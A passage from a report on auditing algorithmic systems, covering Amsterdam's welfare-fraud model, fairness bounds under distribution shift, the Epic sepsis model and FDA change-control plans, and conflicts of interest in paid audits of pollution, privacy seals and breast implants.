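Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about the decision to stop because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the caseworkers discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates thought the city should have worked on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. Stopping was reasonable, since using the model led to more investigations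 for no clear gain. But Berkers's concern is also reasonable, because the city has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

### Why the test did not carry over

The model probably flagged too many people because the developers had set it up on data in which most cases were suspect, so a cutoff of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could easily have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

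The city's measure of bias was sensitive to the change of population. It was the share of each group wrongly flagged, which equals the group's false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. The results table for the original model implies that 53% of Dutch people and 40% of others had nothing to investigate. If the corrected model wrongly flags 14% of each group in such data, its false positive rates must be about 26% and 35%. Suppose the same model is then used on ordinary applicants, and 90% of each group have nothing to investigate. If the false positive rates hold, it will wrongly flag 24% of Dutch people and 31.5% of others.

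*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies changes of this kind, in which the share of positive cases in each group changes but the cases themselves look the same. It proves that some fairness measures, such as false positive rates, then stay exactly the same for a fixed model, while others, including the one Amsterdam chose, change. In the example, though, the change hurts people without Dutch nationality, whereas in Amsterdam Dutch nationals fared worse, so something else must have contributed. Applicants within each group may have differed from the people in the past investigations, the weights may have overcorrected for this new population, or investigators may have applied a vague label differently. Chance may also have played a part. The city could have narrowed down the causes by having a second team judge a sample of the flagged files without seeing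 the first team's verdicts.

### How far a result can move

Of the four ways a system can change after its audit, a change in the people it assesses is the hardest to control, but the share of people who differ from those in the test limits the damage. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring tool passes 45% of group A and 40% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.89. Later, 50 of every 1,000 applicants in each group differ from those in the test. In the worst case, group A's 50 newcomers all pass and replace people who failed, so 500 pass instead of 450. Group B's newcomers all fail and replace people who passed, so 350 pass instead of 400, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

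In general, if a fraction d of a group differs from the tested population, its selection rate can move by at most d, because the tool treats the rest as it did before. With tested rates r_A and r_B, where r_A is the higher, the ratio of B's rate to A's can't fall below

(r_B − d) / (r_A + d)

To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.80 in this example, d must be no more than 0.022. An auditor could honestly certify the ratio of 0.89, but the guarantee would lapse once more than about 2% of each group had changed. The guarantee is even weaker when rates are low. If a welfare model wrongly flags 10% of each of two groups, a d of 0.05 allows those rates to become 5% and 15%. When the measure is wrongful flags, d must also include changes in which applications contain errors.

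The worst case is unlikely. Within each group, the newcomers must all get one decision and the people they replace must all have got the other, and the two groups' pass rates must move in opposite directions. In ordinary turnover, newcomers pass at about the same rate as those who left. Even if group A's newcomers pass at 70% and group B's at 15%, a large difference, the ratio falls only to 0.84.

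The worst case becomes realistic when one feature largely decides the score and applicants from a new source are alike on that feature. For example, a hiring score might depend heavily on unbroken employment. If the employer starts to recruit from group A through an agency that supplies only people with steady work histories, and from group B through a scheme for the long-term unemployed, almost all the new applicants from A will pass and almost all those from B will fail. The same problem could arise in a welfare model that counts addresses if a shelter closed and its residents all applied from temporary housing.

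Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, extended this reasoning to many fairness measures and many ways of measuring change. Where a gap can't grow faster than some known rate as a group changes, their result has the form

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ (rate of growth for each group × change in that group)

In the hiring example, each rate of growth is 1, so the gap of 5 points can grow to at most 15 (5 + 5 + 5). The bound holds whatever caused the change. But someone has to specify how large the change could be, and the auditor can't learn that from the test data.

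### Other places and other years

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad measurement of how well fairness results hold across places and years. Most earlier research had relied on one set of US census records from 1994. Ding and colleagues used newer census surveys to build five prediction tasks, such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task has 255 data sets, one for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

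Researchers trained income models on one state and tested them on the others. The gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to earn above a set income limit widened or narrowed unpredictably from state to state. Even when they adjusted a model to make the groups' shares equal in one state, the shares could be unequal in another. Time mattered much less than location. A model trained on national data from 2014 was a little less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed.

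On this evidence, a certifier should worry more about a new region or client than about a certificate's age. But the stability over time may be partly an effect of pooling data from different states. Chen and colleagues used income data from individual states over the same years and showed that a model's gap could widen between 2014 and 2018, so opposite movements may have cancelled out in the national figures. The economy also grew steadily in those years, and a recession might change applicants much faster. Amsterdam's move from past investigations to all applicants was more like using a model in another state than using it in a later year.

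Some recent work tries to build stability into the model. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability and trains a model so that its guarantee holds for any mix of groups, even if the mix isn't known in advance. This would suit a vendor whose clients have very different proportions of men and women. It wouldn't help if the women who apply to one client differ from the women in the training data, since that is a change within a group.

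### Checking whether a new version is fairer

A vendor that replaces its model will want to know whether the gap between groups has shrunk, and vendors replace language models often. Ionescu and colleagues cite research in which language models that screened CVs favoured stereotypically male names. The size of such a preference may change from one version to the next.

Measuring the change takes a lot of data. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits that compare an updated model with the original on the same people. In one set of 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 people per period, the auditor had to decide whether the gap in true positive rates between two groups had grown or shrunk by more than half a percentage point, or had stayed within that margin. With a common method of calculating the uncertainty, only 81 audits reached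 any conclusion, and three of those were wrong. A different method, applied to the same data, produced 419 conclusions, of which 43 were wrong, including 13 that reported the gap had shrunk when it hadn't. A client would probably prefer an auditor who used the second method, because it gives more definite answers, but would be misled more often.

Auditors usually report the size of a gap without its direction, so random errors can't cancel out. Suppose the old model passes exactly half of each group, and the auditor tests 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other. The measured gap will average about 2 points, although the true gap is zero. If the new model has a true gap of 5 points, the audit will on average report an increase of only 3. Repeating the audit over more periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this error. Ceross and Zhu also want the report to include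 each group's own rates, because a gap can close when the better-treated group does worse.

### Decisions that change the next model's data

Smart Check was meant to learn from investigations, but if Amsterdam had kept using it, it would also have determined which applicants were investigated. The next version would therefore have had little data on the applicants it passed, just as a retrained hiring tool has no data on how the people it rejected would have performed. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which was intrusive and expensive but produced records on everyone. Random checks on a few applicants would have supplied the missing data at far less cost.

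*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the general theory of models that change what they predict. In lending, for example, a borrower whom the model rates as risky pays a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Suppose a group's default rate is 4% plus half of the default rate the model predicts. If the model predicts 4%, 6% of borrowers default. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 6%, and 7% of borrowers default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 7.5%, then 7.75%, and approaches 8%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

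Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point stable. They proved that repeated retraining reaches one if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the error measure is well behaved. If the effect is too strong, each round of retraining can move the model further from a stable point.

A stable model can still be unfair. Suppose a second group has savings to fall back on, so its default rate is 4% plus only a fifth of the predicted rate. Its predicted and actual default rates settle at 5%, compared with 8% for the first group, even though both groups would default equally often if the lender charged everyone as if there were no risk. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find the model perfectly accurate for both groups. To detect the problem, the lender would have to vary interest rates at random for some borrowers and see how often they defaulted.

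Models can also change who uses them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, describes experiments in which releasing a model changes each group's share of the users but leaves the people within each group as they were. For example, members of a group that a lender often rejects may stop applying. The lender's next test then includes fewer of them, so the estimate of how the model treats that group becomes less certain.

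### Certificates with a stated limit

A mathematical certificate can specify how much change it tolerates. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proposes a certificate based on the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of data into another. This distance suits gradual changes better than counting how many people differ. If every applicant's income rises by 1%, every record is different, so d, the measure based on that count, could be close to 1, but the Wasserstein distance is small. The auditor picks a distance δ, calculates the largest gap between groups that any population within δ could produce, and certifies that figure instead of the gap in the sample.

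In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 records from a home-equity credit data set, trained a model on them and calculated its worst-case gap with δ at 0.01. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst-case gap was usually at least as large as the gap in the full data set, as intended. This is good evidence that the method guards against unlucky samples, but the experiment didn't test the effect of a changing population, because the samples and the full data came from the same source.

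A certificate like this would mislead readers less than a bare impact ratio, because they could see when it stops applying. It does not guarantee that the next population will stay within δ. An auditor can estimate a reasonable δ from differences between past years or between clients, but Amsterdam's developers had no earlier live trial to learn from. The certificate also depends on accurate outcome records and covers only the measure the auditor chose. With a larger δ, the guarantee holds through larger population changes, but the certified gap may be too large for any vendor to want to publish.

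### Proofs tied to one version

Cryptography can help with a different problem, in which a vendor has one model audited and then uses another. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's internal numbers. Changing any of those numbers would in practice produce a different code, but outsiders can't work out the model from it. The vendor then runs the model on agreed test data and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed model gave the reported results without seeing the model. Once the system is in use, the vendor can attach a similar proof to each score to show that it came from the same model.

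Such proofs would have helped readers of New York's hiring audits, many of which lacked even a version number. They would also suit a vendor that refuses auditors access to its software for fear of competitors. If the vendor retrains the model, the code no longer matches, so everyone can see that the old result belongs to an earlier version. The calculations require a lot of computing power, though, particularly for large models.

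A proof of this kind shows that somebody did a calculation correctly with a particular model. If the test data consist of random scores or people unlike the real applicants, the proof will still be valid, but the ratio it confirms will be meaningless. It also can't show that the labels were right or that the employer used the same cutoff as the audit. In Amsterdam, it could have confirmed that the live trial used the model that had passed the bias test, but nobody disputed that.

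## Hospital software: approving future changes in advance

Amsterdam's model behaved differently on real applicants than in the city's tests, and hospitals have had the same problem with software they bought. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US medical device regulator now has a procedure for software that keeps changing. The vendor submits a plan for future updates, and the regulator approves it before the updates exist.

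### One model and many accuracy figures

Epic's record-keeping software ran in 56% of US hospitals and health systems when the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* appeared. Epic's sepsis model runs inside that software, scores each patient every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when a score passes the threshold the hospital has chosen.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation, covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.63.

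Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model gave an alert in 843 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by using a doctor's order for antibiotics as a signal. Another Michigan study supports this explanation. The model's accuracy was 62% when the researchers used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered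 a blood culture, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Epic replied that the first study had skipped the tuning that should come before use, and that the hospital's threshold was low (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). With a higher threshold, the model would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. A higher threshold would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

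In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a more flexible type of model and can be trained on a hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, and it performed better than the first version in all four (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

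Two other groups tested the second version in the Boston area. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it locally and compared its performance under three standard definitions of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used it without local training and calculated its accuracy both per patient and per prediction.

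| Test | Version | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | First | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, three definitions | Second | 0.85 to 0.94 | 11% at one threshold and definition |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per hospital stay | Second | 0.86 | 14.5% |
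| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | Second | 0.62 | 4% |

The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. The usual method takes one score per stay, the highest before sepsis begins or, for patients who never develop it, the highest of the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues also checked each hour whether recent scores had correctly predicted the next eight hours. This is closer to how nurses experience the alerts, and by this measure there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A vendor could honestly advertise the 0.86, but a hospital that expected 0.86 from each alert would find the alerts much less reliable.

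Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the second version's threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases.

### A gap that the AUC hides

Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences except those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. The figures from Tuttle and colleagues show why an auditor should also calculate error rates at the threshold in use.

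| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 0.8% | 8.9% | 32.2% |

The model has its highest AUC among the youngest patients. But it generally gives them low scores, so with one threshold for all ages it missed about two thirds of the youngest patients who had sepsis. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it only compares patients within the same age group. The hospital could lower the threshold for younger patients, but that would cause more false alarms among them.

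The differences by race were smaller. The model caught 63% of sepsis cases among white patients and 60% among Black patients. But there were only 77 cases among Black patients, so the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%.

### What the regulator has approved

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, authorises software that counts as a medical device. Epic's sepsis model appears to have no FDA authorisation. When the FDA authorised its first sepsis prediction tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using other tools without FDA review. In April 2026 the agency cleared a tool from Bayesian Health that monitors all adult patients continuously. epocrates, a medical news and reference service, quotes Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, whose research led to that tool, as saying that no other cleared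 device looks for sepsis before a clinician suspects it. Epic's model also looks for sepsis before a clinician suspects it, so her statement implies that the model has not been cleared.

Whether Epic needs clearance is less certain. The FDA said in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a condition should be regulated as a device. Its January 2026 guidance dropped most of the wording that automatically made software for urgent decisions a device, but kept it in at least one place, as National Law Review noted. CITI Program, which trains researchers, still lists sepsis alerts among the functions the FDA treats as devices. It makes little sense for a smaller company to go through review while hundreds of hospitals use a rival product that hasn't.

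Clearance is also a weaker check than many patients would assume. Under the most common route, 510(k), a vendor shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's tool as equivalent to Sepsis ImmunoScore. The older tool makes a single prediction from up to 22 measurements, for patients a clinician already suspects have sepsis. The newer one uses 115 measurements and makes predictions throughout the hospital stay. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) criticises this route because gaps in evidence can pass from each product to the next.

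### The predetermined change control plan

A vendor that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again, which would be impractical for a model that needs retraining every few months. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the vendor can include a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the vendor can make those changes without applying again. In the EU, most vendors of high-risk systems approve their own plans.

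The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the vendor intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the vendor will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) stresses that an authorised plan does not allow a model to learn on its own, be put to new uses or be replaced without restriction.

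Suppose a vendor sells a cleared sepsis model to 20 hospitals. The vendor's plan describes one change, retraining the model every year on the hospitals' latest records. The inputs, the type of model and the intended patients stay the same. If the vendor wanted to add doctors' notes as an input or use the model on children, it would have to apply again.

Under the protocol, the vendor tests each new version on recent patients whose records it did not use for training. The version must catch at least 50% of sepsis cases in every age group, and at least 15% of its alerts must be right. If a released version catches fewer than 45% of cases in any age group over six months, the vendor must withdraw it and restore the previous one. These limits are meant to control two risks that the vendor describes in the impact assessment. Retraining could favour older patients, who account for most sepsis cases,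 and extra alerts could lead nurses to ignore alerts. A fuller plan would add limits by sex and race.

The vendor retrains the model and tests it on 2,400 sepsis cases.

| Age group | Sepsis cases | Caught by current version | Caught by first attempt | Caught by second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 96 (48%) | 112 (56%) |
| 35 to 69 | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 680 (68%) | 670 (67%) |
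| 70 and over | 1,200 | 780 (65%) | 864 (72%) | 852 (71%) |
| Everyone | 2,400 | 1,510 (63%) | 1,640 (68%) | 1,634 (68%) |

The first attempt catches 130 more patients than the current version, but it fails because it catches only 48% of the youngest group's cases. The vendor gives young patients' records more weight and tries again. The second attempt passes, with 17% of its alerts correct, and the vendor releases it without asking the FDA.

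The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A version that really catches 47% of young patients' cases has about a one in five chance of reaching 50% in a test with 200 cases, so a vendor that kept trying would eventually pass by luck.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the targets that the FDA had accepted for the original's sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training set and the test set, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for any subgroup they examined.

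A plan should have both kinds of limit, because fixed targets stop small losses from adding up over several updates.

This arrangement avoids the problem that defeated Upstart's monitor, which was still analysing one model when the company replaced it. The FDA agrees to the pass marks before the new version exists. But the vendor still runs the test and decides whether the version passed, and the FDA doesn't review the result before release. The plan also covers only changes the vendor makes, so the release test isn't run when a hospital opens a cancer ward or changes its threshold. A new cancer ward could matter a good deal, since the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients.

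By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on governing medical AI after its release. It is unclear how many have a change plan.

### Missing results and recalls

The public evidence for authorised devices is often limited. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, 218 had no such study, and the information was missing for 180. Epic's model was apparently never authorised, but it has more published results by age and race than the last 398 devices because hospitals that use it have tested it themselves.

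Clinical studies don't always include results by group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) looked at the same 903 devices. Of the 43 that had been recalled, 13 had clinical studies. One of these studies gave results by sex and two gave results by age.

Ren and colleagues found that vendors had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of this difference may have other causes, which would weaken the case for requiring studies. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After accounting for such features, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

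Recalls are a poor way to detect bias. The most frequently reported problem among the recalled devices was that people had used them differently from how the manufacturer expected. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database can't capture it. A sepsis model could slowly become less accurate for young patients over several years without anyone filing a report.

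### Private certificates for hospitals and vendors

Two private organisations now certify how healthcare organisations manage AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began working in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The partners wanted to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). In their first guidance, they called for hospitals to have policies on local validation and monitoring (24x7, *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance*). The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate in June 2026 (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*).

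The certificate covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, performance monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Coronis Health's *New Joint Commission AI Certification*. The law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman says the Joint Commission does not evaluate individual AI products or judge which uses are appropriate. The first holder was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, which says it monitors its AI tools for safety, performance and possible bias. A patient there can reasonably conclude that somebody is responsible for checking the sepsis alerts, but not that the alerts are accurate.

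URAC, another healthcare accreditor, has separate programmes for organisations that develop AI and those that use it. It calls its certificate an accreditation, although it covers a hospital or vendor rather than the competence of a certification body. The first holders were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks*). URAC advertises the programme as a way for organisations to show that their AI systems are "safe, ethical and patient-centered". Further down the same web page, it states that accreditation does not certify that a system is safe or effective, or that anyone has complied with the law. Only the disclaimer is accurate, and URAC should drop the advertising claim.

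| Approval | Given by | What it covers | Test on the hospital's own patients | After a model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device clearance | FDA, public | One product for a stated use | Not for each hospital | New application for significant changes |
| Change plan | FDA, public | Planned updates to one product | Only if the plan includes it | Vendor tests the new version against agreed pass marks |
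| Responsible-use certificate | Joint Commission, private | A hospital's management of AI | Left to the hospital | Part of the hospital's monitoring |
| Health care AI accreditation | URAC, private | A developer's or user's management of AI | Left to the organisation | Part of the organisation's monitoring |

It is unclear whether either private scheme requires a hospital to repeat its validation when a vendor sends an update. Griffin (2026), in *URAC AIHC Accreditation Development and Standards*, argues for flexible standards, partly because 38 states enacted AI measures in 2025. Flexibility suits the many uses of AI in hospitals, but a short fixed rule would benefit patients more. A certifier could require every hospital to test a new version on its own recent cases before switching on the alerts, and to record how many cases the software caught in each patient group.

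Hospitals can do this without risk to patients. Dutta and colleagues ran the second Epic version in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham for over five months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. They calculated its accuracy for each week and found no decline.

### What continuous monitoring would cost

A regulator could go further and make monitoring a condition of approval, so that a vendor could sell a model only while the vendor kept reporting results from real use. Monitoring would detect changes in patients and hospital practice, which a change plan misses. It would also have exposed the first Epic version's weaknesses sooner. The Michigan researchers used records from 2018 and 2019 but published their results in 2021, and hospitals kept using the model in the meantime.

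The imagined vendor's withdrawal rule shows how hard it is to monitor small groups. Suppose 40 patients under 35 develop sepsis in six months. If the model still catches 56% of such cases, chance alone will push the measured rate below 45% and trigger a withdrawal about 6% of the time. If the true rate has dropped to 40%, the rule will miss the drop about 30% of the time. With 200 cases, false withdrawals would almost never happen and the rule would miss the drop less than 10% of the time, but at the same pace the vendor would need two and a half years to collect that many cases.

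Pooling cases from many hospitals shortens the wait. But as the pymetrics records showed, pooled figures can hide a serious gap in one place, so the vendor should report each hospital's numbers next to the total.

Outcomes can also arrive too late for monitoring to be useful. A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, so monitoring works well for models that predict it. If a model predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within five years, the vendor may have replaced it several times before the first results are complete.

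Even prompt outcomes can mislead, because the alerts influence them. Researchers usually define sepsis as signs of organ failure with a suspected infection, which they infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 15 of 100 alerts are right, and the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for some of the other 85 patients, including five with organ failure from another cause. The records would then contain 20 cases of sepsis, and the model would look more accurate than it is. Prompt treatment can also prevent organ failure, which makes a useful alert look false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the four health systems switched versions, which suggests the distortion was small there, though all four had already been using alerts from the first version.

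Doctors could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of records, including those of patients who never triggered an alert, but their time is expensive. When the Michigan results came out, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente wrote an editorial urging health systems to employ data scientists to evaluate such models locally. Large academic hospitals can afford that, but many small rural hospitals can't, and they also have the fewest cases to test on. A monitoring requirement should therefore fall mainly on the vendor, which receives income from every hospital that uses the model.

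## When the audited company pays the auditor: pollution, privacy seals and breast implants

Companies that commission an AI audit usually choose the auditor, pay the fee and can hire somebody else next time. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes most third-party audits of algorithms this way. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client and put off others. It is unclear how often this leads AI auditors to soften their findings, because hardly anyone repeats their audits. In older certification markets, researchers have compared auditors' reports with independent measurements.

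### False readings in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules included safeguards against the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped measurements.

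With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

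The other plants kept the old rules. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal really was | 66% | 92% |
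| Share of illegal readings reported as legal | 65% | 14% |

The last two rows follow from the first two if auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. Under the old rules, 29 of every 100 readings were false passes. The new rules cut that share by about 80%.

The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one that passes but is not suspiciously low.

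Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that their reports depended on the incentives created by who chose, paid and checked them.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few very dirty plants influence that figure, which falls to 0.11 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took its harshest measures in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. More honest audits of hiring tools might therefore change little in New York, where the audit law sets no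 minimum impact ratio for a regulator to enforce.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't measure what each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised that step. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have started to collude with the people checking them.

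Pollution is also easier to check than bias, because two people can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the results with one legal limit. Bias auditors can disagree in good faith if the standard doesn't specify which measure, applicants or cutoff to use.

### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display to visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware.

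Of the 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of the roughly half a million popular sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, so it wasn't just that TRUSTe's clients ran more complicated sites.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when the people with the most to hide are the most eager to take part in a market. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a site that sells its visitors' addresses to spammers may gain a lot. A strict certifier would reject such a site, while a lax one certifies it and collects the fee.

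A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and of 3,416 complaints received since January 2003, it found none that required a member to change anything. The quality of its members also seems to have declined. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe listed in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 it listed in January 2006 did. This rate is below 5.4%, apparently because the full list includes less popular sites. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years and had to assume that sites hadn't changed. If that assumption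 is roughly right, the first members gave the seal a good reputation that later members took advantage of.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict spyware or the volume of email, so some members failed tests that it had never promised to run. That is a fair defence of TRUSTe's honesty, but it doesn't help a visitor who took the seal to mean that a site was safe.

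BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to join a local bureau and evaluated them in detail. Only three of the 287 sites in the sample with its privacy seal failed. That is too few sites to show that they were safer than average, but there was no sign of adverse selection. But the process was slow, and relatively few sites applied. BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe's continued.

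### Certified breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and about 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell implants in the EU. The company appointed TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017).

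Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP deceived its auditors, but invoices and delivery notes could have shown that it was buying the wrong silicone.

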